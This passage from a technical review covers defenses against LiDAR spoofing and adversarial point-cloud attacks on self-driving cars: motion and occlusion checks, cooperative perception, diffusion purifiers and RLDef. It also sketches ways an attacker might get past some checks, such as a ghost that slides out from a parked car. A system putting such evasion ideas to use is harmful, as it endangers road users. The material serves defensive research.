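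The simplest lasting attack repeats the same 100-nanosecond echo delay in every scan, which keeps the ghost 15 m ahead of the victim. If the victim moves forward 1 m per scan, the ghost does too, so it appears to be a car ahead travelling at the same 10 m/s. The ghost becomes easier to detect when the victim changes speed or direction. If the victim brakes at 4 m/s², the ghost immediately slows at the same rate. If the victim turns at 10 degrees a second, the ghost moves sideways at about 2.6 m/s, which no car can do. A check could look for objects that copy the victim's movements, but 3D-TC2 compares only class labels and ADoPT looks only for clusters with no match in earlier scans. Such a ghost may also do less harm, because a planner that wants a two-second gap would slow to 7.5 m/s rather than stop.

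A ghost that stays at one place in the world is harder to expose. If the victim drives toward it and is 15 m away after 32 scans, the ghost has to start at 46 m, and the attacker must send each false echo 6.7 nanoseconds earlier than in the previous scan. Sato and colleagues did something similar on a real road when they held a ghost wall in place in front of a car approaching at 60 km/h. A stationary ghost has an apparent speed of zero, like a parked car. Its points will jitter, because spoofers can place them only to within about 10 cm, and a 10 cm shift between two scans looks like a speed of 1 m/s. But a check strict enough to reject the ghost for this jitter would probably also reject real cars, since the boxes around them shift a little from scan to scan.

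The ghost's first appearance is still suspicious, but real cars also come into view at long range, where they return few points. In KITTI, a car 45 to 50 m away returns 36 points on average, while the ghost wall already had 248 at 50 to 60 m. An attacker could start far away with a few points and add more as the victim approaches.

The attacker could also avoid a sudden appearance. Most of ADoPT's misses were ghosts that touched a real object, because the clustering joined the two. Cho and colleagues consider these misses harmless, since the car would react to the real object anyway. But a ghost could first appear against a parked car and then slide into the lane over the next second, as a car pulling out would, so that its points were consistent with earlier frames at every step. Nobody has tested this attack on ADoPT, but it is not obvious how the clustering rule would catch it.

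The parked ghosts have the most natural motion. Unfortunately, Zhang and colleagues found that every detector in ATLAS also accepted them most readily, at every ghost size.

PercepGuard, a camera defense from *That Person Moves Like A Car* (2023), checks whether an object's track over time fits the class the software assigned it. When it also used the car's own speed, it detected 99% of adaptive attacks with 5% false alarms. *FlyTrap* (2025) reports an attack on target-following cameras that got past PercepGuard at every threshold tried. The attack caused no motion that the check classed as abnormal. LiDAR motion checks have not yet been tested against this kind of attack.

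### Real objects can appear suddenly too

A check that flags sudden appearances will also flag some real objects, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van or a car that enters from a side street, because earlier scans don't show them.

This affects ADoPT more when the object emerges quickly. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s comes 15 cm further into view with each scan. Each new strip lies close to points from the previous scan, so ADoPT links them and accepts the person. A car crossing at 10 m/s comes a meter further into view with each scan. A whole car 15 to 20 m away returns about 400 points in KITTI, so the first meter might return 100, well above ADoPT's minimum for a cluster. The first scan could therefore raise a false alarm, but by the second, ADoPT has earlier points to link the car to.

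That recovery depends on what the system does with the points it flags. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting them at once, so that a lasting ghost never enters the history and stands out again in every new scan. But a real car deleted by mistake also stays out of the history and stands out again in the next scan. If the system keeps the points instead, both the real car and the ghost stop standing out after one scan.

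The natural compromise is to accept an object as real only after it has lasted for several scans, which trackers already do to some extent. But a car moving at 10 m/s travels 1 m during each scan it waits, and those meters matter most when a person steps out from behind a van. A laser that can fire for three seconds will also outlast any wait short enough to be safe.

Earlier scans can show whether a newly detected car could have been hidden from view, which is better evidence than its sudden appearance alone. If the laser passed through a spot and reached the road beyond it a tenth of a second ago, that spot was empty, and a car standing there now is very suspicious. If a truck blocked the view, a car emerging from behind it is unremarkable. Neither 3D-TC2 nor ADoPT uses this distinction. Doing so would combine a motion check with the occlusion rules behind CARLO.

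### Asking a neighboring car

Another car nearby can settle some of these cases directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, have cars exchange their scans. Suppose car A is under attack and car B is not:

1. Car A receives B's scan and position and converts B's points to its own coordinates. It removes the ground and everything already on its map, such as walls.
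2. For each obstacle, it computes the occupied area, meaning the patch of ground that the obstacle covers plus the patch hidden behind it.
3. If some of the points in one of A's boxes fall outside every area that B's scan marks as occupied, the obstacle is fake. If they all fall inside, it is real.
4. Car A then looks at points that belong to none of its boxes. If they fall outside B's occupied areas, the software reports a removal attack. If they fall inside, it reports either a removal attack or an adversarial object.
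5. The region to avoid is the overlap between A's occupied areas and B's.

A ghost 8 m in front of A fails the third step, because B's laser reaches the ground there. The test doesn't depend on whether the ghost moves, so it also catches a parked ghost that would pass a motion check.

Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that the overlap always contains the real obstacles, given their assumptions, chiefly that at most one attack happens at a time and that a spoofer can corrupt only one LiDAR. They argue that a spoofer's laser reaches only a narrow angle, and that fooling two cars consistently would take several spoofers working together. An attack that uses a physical object can affect both LiDARs, because both cars scan the object.

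The proof also assumes that a removal attack leaves false points between the victim and the hidden object, which then count as an obstacle in A's scan. In the attack by Cao and colleagues, however, the sensor discards the false echoes and nothing remains. Car A would then have no occupied area at that spot, so the overlap with B's would be empty. As written, the method would drop a pedestrian whom B can detect. Avoiding everything that either car reports would solve this, but the cars would then also avoid every ghost object.

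The researchers tested the method on four scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, with two cars 20 m apart. One scene had no attack, one had a ghost cylinder of 1 m radius in front of car A, and two had noise that hid a pedestrian standing 12 m away. The method classified all four correctly. In a further simulation, the car's controller steered around the region the method had marked unsafe. The researchers report no detection rate or false alarm rate, and four scenes are too few to estimate either.

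Real traffic would be much harder. If B's estimate of its own heading is off by one degree, a point 20 m away shifts by 35 cm. If the two scans are 50 ms apart, a car at 10 m/s moves half a meter between them. The method allows some margin for measurement noise, but a large margin would let through ghosts close to real objects. Raw scans also take a lot of bandwidth. At Waymo's average of 177,000 points per scan, with three four-byte coordinates per point, ten scans a second come to about 21 megabytes a second before compression. B also has to be nearby, with a clear view of the relevant part of the road.

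Car A must also trust what B sends. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) studies attacks in which vehicles share false data. A dishonest neighbor could mount such an attack without a laser.

### More sensors on the same car

Many self-driving cars already carry several LiDARs with overlapping views. Their relative positions are known, and comparing them requires neither radio nor trust.

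Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues (2025) tested how much extra LiDARs help against attacks that hide objects in *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks*. They simulated a car with one, two or three LiDARs, ran Autoware with a CenterPoint detector, and used two published attacks: moving up to 400 of an object's points 1 to 3 m back, and erasing a sector up to 40 degrees wide. Autoware merges the scans before detection, so an intact sensor fills in part of what the attacked one has lost. The table shows how much lower the attacks' success rates were with two or three LiDARs than with one.

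| Target and attack | Two LiDARs | Three LiDARs |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, points moved back | about 75% | about 83% |
| Vehicle, points erased | about 65% | about 83% |
| Pedestrian, points moved back | about 100% | about 100% |
| Pedestrian, points erased | about 55% | about 75% |

The pedestrian rows are less reliable because the detector was poor at finding the simulated pedestrians even without an attack. Lee and colleagues gave their attacker more points and a wider angle than the original point-moving attack had, but the laser still reached only one sensor. One attacker might reach two LiDARs on the same roof, since they are much closer together than LiDARs on two cars.

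Merging does not help against ghosts in the same way, because the false points stay in the merged scan. The software would have to compare the scans for places where one LiDAR records a car and the other records the road behind it. Lee and colleagues mentioned this possibility but tested only hiding attacks.

A camera can do a similar job. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tracks distinctive corners and edges across camera frames to find their 3D positions. It then predicts where they should appear in the next image, given the car's movement, and compares the prediction with the actual image. If an obstacle suddenly appears or vanishes in the LiDAR data while the camera features in that area continue as before, the LiDAR and camera data are inconsistent. *PhyScout* also checks for flickering, since many attacks work only at certain distances and angles and therefore work intermittently.

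PhyScout was tested in CARLA with Apollo 7.0 and on a real vehicle. The paper reports that it detects attacks within 100 ms on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. The paper excludes very dim light and heavy fog, and acknowledges that relying on the camera alone creates a single point of failure. On an unlit road at night, LiDAR's main advantage is that it supplies its own light, but the camera can contribute little to the check.

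## Can a diffusion model restore an attacked scan?

A check on occlusion or motion can warn the driving software that a scan is wrong, but the software still has to drive on that scan. Purification tries to repair the points before the detector runs. The most ambitious version uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. Researchers train the model on clean data so it learns what genuine point clouds look like, then use it to make an attacked point cloud more like them.

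### Adding noise to remove an attack

A diffusion purifier first makes the input worse. It adds random noise to every coordinate until the noise drowns the attacker's careful changes, and then a trained network takes the noise out again in small steps. The first half follows the formula

x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε,

where x is a coordinate of an attacked point and ε is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The value α starts at 1, which means no noise, and every step multiplies it by a number slightly below 1. Near 0, hardly anything but noise remains.

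The defender has to decide when to stop adding noise. If an attacker shifts the points of a 4 m car by 10 cm, and the software scales the car to fit a cube with coordinates from −1 to 1, one unit is 2 m and the shift is 0.05 units. Measured at the scale of the car in the cube, the noise has a standard deviation of √((1 − α)/α) units.

| α | Noise on each point | The 10 cm shift compared with the noise | What the noisy car looks like |
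|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 2 cm | 5 times as large | Intact, and so is the attack |
| 0.99 | 20 cm | Half as large | The outline is visible, but small details are gone |
| 0.5 | 2 m | One twentieth | A shapeless cloud wider than the car |

With too little noise the attack survives, and with too much the network has to invent a car.

To remove the noise, the network guesses ε and solves the formula for x. Suppose a point belongs at 0.40, the attacker has moved it to 0.45, and with α = 0.99 the random draw is −1.2. The noisy coordinate is then 0.328. A network that guessed −1.2 exactly would return 0.45, with the attack intact. But the network has learned only clean cars, and on a clean car a coordinate of 0.328 implies a draw of −0.70. If it guesses that, it returns 0.40. The purifier works by mistaking the attacker's shift for noise, so the shift must be small enough to pass for noise.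 (A real model does this over many small steps.)

A shift that many points share is harder to hide with noise. If an attacker pushes 100 neighboring points on a bumper outward by 10 cm, 20 cm of noise on each point averages out to about 2 cm over the group, so the bulge remains. The network will remove it only if clean cars never have such a bulge.

The right amount of noise also depends on the attack, which a defender on the road does not know in advance. Gülşen, Cengiz and colleagues (2024), in *PCLD*, searched for the best number of noise steps, out of 200, for each combination of five object classifiers and six attacks. Against an attack that shifts points within a fixed limit, 10 steps worked best for one classifier and 95 for another. Against an attack that deletes points, the best number was 80 for one classifier and zero for two others, so purifying the input did not help those two.

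### Purifiers for single objects

Researchers developed these methods on single objects. They usually test them on ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer-drawn objects in 40 categories. A classifier has to identify each object's category from 1,024 points sampled evenly across its surface.

DUP-Net (2019) deletes outliers, points unusually far from their neighbors, and then uses a second network to add points and smooth the surface. IF-Defense (2020) also deletes outliers, but then moves the remaining points onto an estimated surface and spaces them more evenly.

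*PointDP* (Sun, Nie and colleagues, 2022) applies diffusion to the same problem, using 10 of 200 noise steps. Because a point cloud has no color or texture to guide the repair, a separate encoder first summarizes the attacked object, and the network uses this summary while it removes the noise. Without a defense, most attacks cut the classifiers' accuracy to zero. With PointDP, accuracy under attack averaged 75.9% across six classifiers, while accuracy on clean objects fell by 4.9 points. *Ada3Diff* (2022) proposes an adaptive form of diffusion, which makes sense because different attacks call for different amounts of noise.

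*A Critical Revisit of Adversarial Robustness in 3D Point Cloud Recognition* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the PointDP paper, reports that PointDP outperforms earlier methods by 12.6% to 40.3%. The lower figure comes from the comparison with IF-Defense. Gülşen and colleagues got a different ranking. The table shows the accuracy they measured against the attack that shifts points within a fixed limit.

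| Classifier | No defense | DUP-Net | IF-Defense | PointDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 4% | 60% | 79% | 70% |
| PointNet++ | 0% | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| DGCNN | 1% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| PCT | 3% | 37% | 72% | 56% |
| CurveNet | 4% | 55% | 66% | 78% |

IF-Defense beat PointDP in 19 of the 30 combinations of classifier and attack and tied in one, even though the team had tuned PointDP's noise steps separately for each combination. The team's own method, PCLD, which also denoises the features inside the classifier after each layer, beat PointDP in 26. Diffusion is clearly a useful defense for single objects, but these results do not show that it is better than IF-Defense, the older surface method.

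### Did adversarial training work?

The main alternative to purification is adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked examples. It had seemed to work well for object classifiers, but Sun, Nie and colleagues argue that much of this success was only apparent, because the tests used attacks that could not find the right direction in which to change the input.

A white-box attack follows the gradient, which measures how the output changes when a point moves slightly. Classifiers such as DGCNN and PCT contain layers that pick each point's nearest neighbors and combine their features. Because a neighbor is either picked or not, the gradient captures the effect of moving the chosen neighbors but not the effect of a small movement that changes which neighbors the layer picks. An attack that follows the gradient may therefore miss changes that would fool the network. Researchers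 call this gradient obfuscation.

A black-box attack avoids the problem by making small random changes and estimating a good direction from the resulting outputs. The team ran both kinds of attack on three adversarially trained classifiers, with shifts of up to 0.05 in the cube. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

| Attack | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 90.6% | 89.7% |
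| AutoAttack (gradient) | 40.5% | 56.4% | 47.2% |
| SPSA (black-box) | 56.7% | 7.8% | 11.4% |
| Nattack (black-box) | 55.1% | 5.4% | 6.5% |

An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. On DGCNN and PCT, the attackers without access did far better, which is strong evidence that the gradients were misleading. PointNet is a useful control because it has no neighbor-picking layers, and the gradient attack was stronger on it, as expected. PointNet's 40.5% also shows that adversarial training gave some real protection when the gradients were sound.

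The team admits that PointDP depends on obscured gradients too, and *DiffAttack* (2023) reports a successful attack on diffusion purifiers for images.

### From one object to a whole street

The method used on ModelNet40 objects doesn't work on a street scan, and the first reason is scale. PointPillars covers a block of space 80 m wide. Scaling that block to a cube from −1 to 1 would make one unit equal to 40 m, and the noise level that blurred a single car by 20 cm would move every point by 4 m, about the length of a car. Keeping the noise at 20 cm would require a standard deviation of 0.005 in those units, so the network would have to be more precise than the single-object models ever needed to be.

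The second difficulty is that a scan has 100,000 points or more, dense on nearby surfaces and sparse on distant ones, while every ModelNet40 object has 1,024 evenly spaced points. Noise of 20 cm moves the few points on a distant pedestrian by nearly half the width of the body, leaving little to show that they belonged to a person.

Most of a LiDAR scene is empty, and often it should be. A diffusion model that fills in missing points would have to distinguish the shadow behind a real car, which should have no points, from a sector whose points a laser has erased.

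Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models-Based Purification for Common Corruptions on Robust 3D Object Detection*, found that on unaltered KITTI scans, DUP-Net cut PointPillars' AP for cars from 78.4 to 54.2, and IF-Defense cut it to 59.4. The researchers suggest that the outlier filters delete distant cars, whose few points look like stray ones. They did not test this explanation, but it fits how the filters work.

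### LiDARPure repairs the scan in small pieces

The same team built LiDARPure, which avoids the problem of scale by never treating the street as one object. It works in five steps:

1. The software divides the scan into small units, either voxels (cubes 20 cm on a side) or pillars (columns with a 15 cm base).
2. An encoder taken from VoxelNet or PointPillars computes a summary of the points in each unit, called its latent features.
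3. The diffusion model adds noise to the points of each unit over 1,000 steps.
4. A network removes the noise in 50 larger steps, using the latent features as a guide.
5. The software puts the units back together and thins out surplus points before the detector runs.

The network learns in the usual way, by predicting the noise that the training program added. Cai and colleagues also gave it a second goal, the recovery loss:

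L_rec = Σ ( ‖z̄ − z₀‖ + H(ū, u′) ).

The sum runs over all units. The first term compares the latent features of the clean unit, z̄, with those of the purified one, z₀. The second, H, is the Hausdorff distance between the clean points ū and the purified points u′. It is the largest gap between any point in one set and its nearest neighbor in the other. If the network restores every point in a voxel to within 1 cm except one that is 8 cm off, H is 8 cm. That point would have little effect on a loss based on averages.

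The team tested 19 kinds of simulated damage, including snow, fog, random shifts and missing patches, at the middle of five severity levels. The table gives PointPillars' AP for KITTI cars of moderate difficulty.

| Damage to the scan | No defense | DUP-Net | IF-Defense | LiDARPure, voxels | LiDARPure, pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 54.2 | 59.4 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| Snow | 36.5 | 26.2 | 28.2 | 44.6 | 44.0 |
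| Fog | 64.3 | 43.4 | 47.4 | 71.7 | 71.5 |
| Random shifts (Gaussian) | 74.7 | 50.4 | 59.3 | 77.1 | 76.5 |
| Missing patches on objects | 61.8 | 41.9 | 44.3 | 66.2 | 65.7 |
| Distorted moving objects | 50.2 | 33.8 | 37.4 | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| Average of all 19 | 65.5 | 45.5 | 49.5 | 68.0 | 67.9 |

LiDARPure barely harms undamaged scans, unlike both older purifiers, but its benefit is small. Damage to the scans lowered PointPillars' AP by 12.9 points on average, and LiDARPure recovered 2.5 of them, about a fifth. The 20% improvement reported in the paper's abstract matches the relative gain in snow and rain, the best cases. Average AP rose from 67.7 to 69.6 for PointRCNN and from 72.6 to 74.4 for PV-RCNN.

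The recovery loss accounts for all of the gain on PointPillars. With an ordinary squared-distance loss instead, the average AP was 64.1, lower than without any defense. The result is also sensitive to the size of the units, which the team chose by comparing results on the same 19 kinds of damage. Some of the 2.5-point gain may therefore come from tuning on the test conditions.

Cai and colleagues present purification as an alternative to adversarial training, which they say suffers from obscured gradients in detectors too. They compared purification with training on simulated weather instead of gradient attacks, so the comparison does not test their claim about gradients. PointPillars trained on snow scored 39.5 in snow, up from 36.5, but did slightly worse in rain and fog. This is fair evidence that training on one kind of weather does not carry over to another.

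### More than a second per scan

LiDARPure took 1.31 seconds per scan with voxels and 1.29 seconds with pillars on an RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card. That is about 13 times too slow for a LiDAR that turns ten times a second. A car at 60 km/h travels about 22 m while LiDARPure processes one scan.

Larger units are faster but less accurate.

| Size of unit | Voxels: time per scan | Voxels: average AP | Pillars: time per scan | Pillars: average AP |
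|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 2.74 s | 64.1 | 1.67 s | 68.1 |
| 15 cm | 2.16 s | 67.8 | 1.29 s | 67.9 |
| 20 cm | 1.31 s | 68.0 | 0.94 s | 64.2 |
| 25 cm | 0.85 s | 65.2 | 0.56 s | 60.6 |
| 30 cm | 0.64 s | 58.9 | 0.33 s | 52.3 |

PointPillars scored 65.5 on the damaged scans with no defense, and every setting faster than 1.29 seconds lowered that score. Using fewer denoising steps also did harm. With five steps instead of 50, PV-RCNN's AP under random shifts was below 20, compared with 65.1 with no defense. Cai and colleagues accept that the method is too slow for real-time driving and suggest using it where speed matters less, such as in some robots.

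### Weather does not aim at the detector

LiDARPure's tests covered only weather, sensor noise and similar faults. The paper calls its scores "robust AP" and discusses adversarial attacks at length, but it reports no results against a ghost car, a laser that erases points or an object on a roof. Unlike snow, an attacker chooses the changes that most affect the detector.

LiDARPure will probably struggle with ghosts because it processes each unit on its own, and a 20 cm piece of a copied car looks like a 20 cm piece of a real one. Nothing inside the unit shows that the car is in an impossible place. In snowy scans, the purifier generated extra points around the few that remained on a vehicle, which made the vehicle easier to detect. A ghost made of 60 points looks much like a car thinned out by snow, so the purifier might well fill in the ghost too. An object on a car's roof is also hard to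 recognize as an attack, because each small piece of cardboard is an ordinary surface.

LiDARPure also struggles with erased cars. Its paper reports that it cannot restore a completely empty region, which is what the strongest removal attacks leave. The results for missing patches suggest that it has a better chance with a car that has lost only some of its points.

The latent features are another possible weakness. If the noise per step grows evenly, as is common, LiDARPure's 1,000 steps bring α down to about 0.08. The purifier then keeps only 28% of each original coordinate (√0.08) and adds noise more than three times as strong, so the repair depends heavily on the latent features. The encoder computes those features from the damaged scan, so during an attack they would carry the attacker's changes into the repair without the noise masking them.

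Cai and colleagues also found that purified points do not return to the regular pattern of the LiDAR's beams. An occlusion check such as CARLO follows individual rays, so a system that combined it with purification would have to run the check on the original scan.

### LiDAR-SPD removes impossible points first

The team's next method, *LiDAR-SPD* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), does address attackers. It arranges the points by their direction from the sensor, which is called a spherical projection, and uses this to delete points inserted in occluded regions, where a nearer surface should have blocked the laser. A diffusion model then regenerates the points to bring them closer to a clean scan.

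On KITTI, LiDAR-SPD reportedly lowered the success rates of various attacks by 60%. This could be a relative drop, for example from 90% to 36%, or a drop of 60 percentage points, from 90% to 30%. Either would be a large improvement, and this result is the most direct evidence that diffusion can help a 3D detector under attack.

How much it would help on a road depends on which attacks the figure covers. A program that edits recorded scans can put a point behind a wall, but a laser normally cannot, because its false echo replaces the one from the wall. Deleting occluded points is therefore most useful against digital edits that no spoofer could produce. A ghost 6 m ahead is usually the nearest thing on its rays, so the first step would not delete it. The diffusion step would have to remove it, which is difficult for the reasons already seen in LiDARPure's design.

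### A cheaper repair in the range image

Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, argue that diffusion purifiers, including LiDAR-SPD, are often far larger than the networks they protect. Their alternative, DU-AP, works on the range image without diffusion. They built it for segmentation networks, which label every point.

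DU-AP treats purification as a search for the range image Y that minimizes

½‖Yₙ − Y‖² + λ · R(Y) + μ‖∇ₕY‖²,

where Yₙ is the attacked image. The first term keeps the result close to what the sensor recorded. The second, R, stands for properties of clean range images that a small network learns from data. The third penalizes differences between horizontal neighbors. The numbers λ and μ set the balance.

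Solving this exactly for every scan would take many rounds of calculation. DU-AP runs only five, which are tuned in training to get as close as possible to the exact solution. Each round adjusts the image to lower the formula's value, then passes it through the small network. The whole purifier has about 50,000 parameters, compared with 4 million in the segmentation network and 5 million in ATOP, another purifier, which is based on a generative network.

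In this format, changing the distance in a cell moves the point along its own laser ray, so the output still looks like something a LiDAR could record. However, the third term causes a problem at the edges of objects. If a pedestrian stands 10 m away in front of a wall at 30 m, the squared difference between two neighboring cells at the pedestrian's edge is 400. Changing one of those cells to 20 m replaces that difference with two differences of 10 m, whose squares add up to 200. The formula therefore favors a point hanging in the air between the person and the wall, and the learned part has to prevent that.

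The attack in these tests uses the segmentation network's gradient to change the distances in the range image within a fixed limit. The scores are IoU, the number of points that the network and the labels both assign to a class divided by the number that either assigns to it. SemanticKITTI and SemanticPOSS are datasets of labeled scans.

| | SemanticKITTI, strongest attack | SemanticPOSS, medium attack | SemanticPOSS, medium attack, cars only |
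|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.647 | 0.527 | 0.787 |
| Attacked, no defense | 0.417 | 0.365 | 0.417 |
| Attacked, network retrained on attacks | 0.531 | 0.431 | 0.671 |
| Attacked, then ATOP | 0.561 | 0.445 | 0.528 |
| Attacked, then DU-AP | 0.575 | 0.460 | 0.547 |

DU-AP has the best average on both datasets with a hundredth of ATOP's parameters. It recovered 69% to 74% of the lost IoU on SemanticKITTI. On SemanticPOSS it recovered 57% to 59%, slightly less than the 60% that the researchers claim for every setting. But retraining the network did much better than either purifier on cars, which are the target of most attacks on driving systems.

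Gkillas and colleagues also installed DU-AP on a demonstration vehicle with a 16-beam LiDAR and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer small enough for a car, and recorded 20 minutes of city driving. They describe the purifier as fast enough for real time, but they report its number of parameters, not its time per scan. A small network that runs at full resolution on every cell can take longer than its size suggests.

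These recordings had no human labels, so the researchers used the segmentation network's own output on the clean scans as the correct answer. A perfect repair would score 1. At the weakest of three attack strengths, the attack lowered the score to 0.437 and DU-AP raised it to 0.541. At the strongest, the figures were 0.325 and 0.401. DU-AP recovered between 11% and 18% of the loss on the vehicle's recordings, far less than on the public datasets. This may be partly because the segmentation network was trained on SemanticKITTI's 64-beam scans and not on data from the vehicle's sensor.

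## Can adversarial points be cut out of a suspicious cluster?

LiDARPure takes more than a second to rework a whole scan, although an attack on one car changes only a small part of it. It takes less computation to look for the one place where a car may be hidden and delete points only there. This suits attacks with physical objects, where deleting the extra points may be enough for the detector to find the car again.

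### Finding what the detector missed

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, described how to find such a place. Their defense, RLDef, checks the incoming scans in four steps:

1. The software finds the road and deletes its points. The algorithm, RANSAC, fits many planes to small random samples of points and keeps the plane that lies close to the most points.
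2. It keeps only the points in a rectangle straight ahead, whose size depends on the width of the lane and the reliable range of the LiDAR.
3. It groups these points with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points with enough close neighbors and discards stray ones. It then merges small clusters with a large one nearby, because a piece of cardboard beside a car may form its own cluster.
4. It compares the result with the detector's output. A cluster where the detector has reported nothing is suspicious.

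The rest of the defense runs only when there is a suspicious cluster, so it never filters a car that the detector has already found and avoids the damage that outlier filters do to ordinary scans. *Dynamic Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports an AP of 83.98 on clean KITTI scans with RLDef and 83.37 without it. The trigger also makes it possible to use purifiers designed for single objects in traffic. These need an object already separated from the scene, and the attack has disabled the detector that would normally separate it.

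The same rule makes the trigger useless against ghosts. A ghost is a cluster that the detector has reported, so the software leaves it alone. In tests by Yihan Xu and colleagues, ghost attacks succeeded exactly as often with RLDef as with no defense. The trigger also fails when a laser has erased all of a car's points, because no cluster is left to find. Deleting points can help against some ghosts, but the defense has to find them in a different way. *MirrorGuard* (2026), for example, removes the false returns that a mirror creates.

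A suspicious cluster can appear without an attack. On a curve or at a T-junction, the rectangle ahead of the vehicle can contain a roadside billboard, and snow or fog can also form clusters. A vehicle that braked for every cluster would brake far too often, so the defenses first try to recover a car from the cluster.

The trigger also depends on the detector reporting nothing where the hidden car is, so an attacker might get past it by making the detector report a small, wrong object there. None of the studies that use the trigger tested this.

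### Deleting points at random

The simplest way to clean a scan is simple random sampling (SRS), which deletes points at random. In the version *DUP-Net* describes, each point has a 50% chance of staying. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023), a survey, calls the method "crude but very fast" and says it usually drops 500 points from a single object. *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* (2019) tested random removal, commenting that it would probably not be very effective.

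SRS does little against cardboard because it deletes points from the car and the cardboard at the same rate. If a cluster has 400 points from the car and 100 from the cardboard, deleting half at random leaves about 200 and 50, so the detector still receives the same misleading pattern at half the density. SRS works better against ghosts, since a ghost of 100 points may no longer resemble a car when only 50 remain. In tests by Yihan Xu's team, applying SRS to whole scans cut PointPillars' AP from 83.37 to 75.15.

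### Searching for the points to delete

When RLDef finds a suspicious cluster, it slows the vehicle and searches for points whose removal makes the detector report a car.

The search uses three boxes, and the software deletes every point inside them. Two opposite corners define a box, so each box takes six numbers and all three take 18. A small neural network chooses these numbers one after another, taking its earlier choices into account. The software then runs the detector on the remaining points and calculates a reward,

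R = C + α·I − β·V.

C is the detector's confidence that there is a car. V is the total volume of the boxes, which the formula penalizes because large boxes would delete the car as well. I measures how well the boxes overlap with places that helped in earlier attempts. To track these places, the software divides the space into small cells and adds one to a cell's score whenever a box covers it and the confidence passes a threshold. α and β set the balance between the terms.

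The network then learns from the attempt by lowering

L = −R · Σ ln pₜ,

where pₜ is the probability it had given to its t-th choice. After a high reward, this makes the same choices more likely next time. If the boxes happen to cover half of a ball on the car's roof and the confidence rises, for instance, the next attempts will tend to land near the ball. This technique, learning from rewards, is called reinforcement learning.

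Once the search ends, the software applies the resulting set of boxes to the next three scans. If the detector finds the car in at least two of those scans, the software treats the attack as confirmed, and the vehicle stops or changes lanes.

The team tested RLDef with the detector PIXOR on KITTI scans, with a hidden car 40 to 65 m ahead. The four attacks were AdvLo's objects in chosen places, the optimized roof shapes by Tu and colleagues, AE-Morpher's rebuilt shapes, and the backdoor attack BALiDAR. RLDef recovered 81% to 97% of the cars and took 2.6 to 5.1 seconds per scan. Placing three boxes at random recovered only about a third of the cars and took more than eight seconds.

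The search time matters more than the recovery rate. In road tests with a parked sedan and a 32-beam LiDAR, the team estimated how far the vehicle would be from the sedan when RLDef confirmed the attack. In the cardboard attack, a vehicle that started 50 to 55 m away at 24 km/h would have 25 m left, having covered about 28 m in roughly four seconds. At 60 km/h, it would cover almost 70 m in four seconds and hit the sedan before the search finished, unless it had already slowed sharply.

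The search could also create false cars, because it looks for deletions that raise the detector's confidence in a car, which is close to what an attacker does, and detectors accept cars with very few points. Tests on 30 simulated scans of a roadside billboard produced no false cars, even with a lower confidence threshold, but a sample that small is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

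Finally, the team assumed that the attacker uses as few objects as possible. If an attacker added spare objects, the search would have to find and delete enough of them to make the car reappear.

### Estimating the hidden car's surface

RLDef is slow because the attacker's objects could have any shape and be anywhere around the car. The object the attacker wants to hide is much more predictable because it is usually an ordinary car. For their next defense, Yan Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate where the car's surface is.

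The network takes in the whole suspicious cluster, including the attacker's points, and outputs a set of points on the surface of the car it expects to be there. For each recorded point p, the software then computes

d = min ‖p − q‖²,

where q runs over the estimated surface points. If d is greater than a threshold T, the software deletes p. It puts the remaining points back into the scan and runs the detector again.

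The estimated surface is too rough for detection, so the software uses it only as a guide and never adds its points to the scan. Unlike a diffusion purifier, this defense therefore cannot generate a car that the sensor did not record, although it may leave points that look like one.

The network has two decoders that produce the surface, one with 128 points and the other with 512. The software uses the 512-point decoder for clusters of more than 256 points and the 128-point decoder for the rest. For an average KITTI car, the switch to the 128-point decoder happens somewhere beyond 20 m. In one example with a distant car, the 512-point decoder placed some points outside the car, and such points would protect the attacker's points from deletion.

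Training minimizes the sum of three losses, with weights α and β:

L = L_c + α·L_p + β·L_d.

- L_c checks whether the software deletes the right points. A hard cutoff at T would give the training no gradient to follow, so the software uses a smooth curve, sigmoid(μ·(d − T)), which rises from 0 to 1 around T. The loss is the mean squared difference from the correct label, 1 for the attacker's points and 0 for the car's.
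- L_p is the Chamfer distance between the estimated surface and the true one, the same kind of measure that ADoPT uses to match scans.
- L_d compares how curved the two surfaces are at matching points. It takes the spread of a point's neighbors in three perpendicular directions, λ₁ ≤ λ₂ ≤ λ₃, and computes λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃). On a flat door this is close to 0. If the neighbors spread equally in all directions, it is 1/3.

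The best threshold T depends on how accurate the surface is, so the team alternated between training the network with T fixed and adjusting T with the network fixed, and settled on T = 0.08. Because d is a squared distance, this corresponds to about 28 cm if the coordinates are in meters. The defense worked less well at the other thresholds they tried, from 0.04 to 0.12, or about 20 to 35 cm.

The decoder's low resolution may explain why a much smaller threshold would not work. If the decoder spreads 128 points evenly over the rear and one side of a car, about 8 m² in total, the points are 25 cm apart. A genuine point in the middle of four of them is about 18 cm from each, so even a small error in the estimate could put it beyond a 20 cm threshold.

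### How many hidden cars came back

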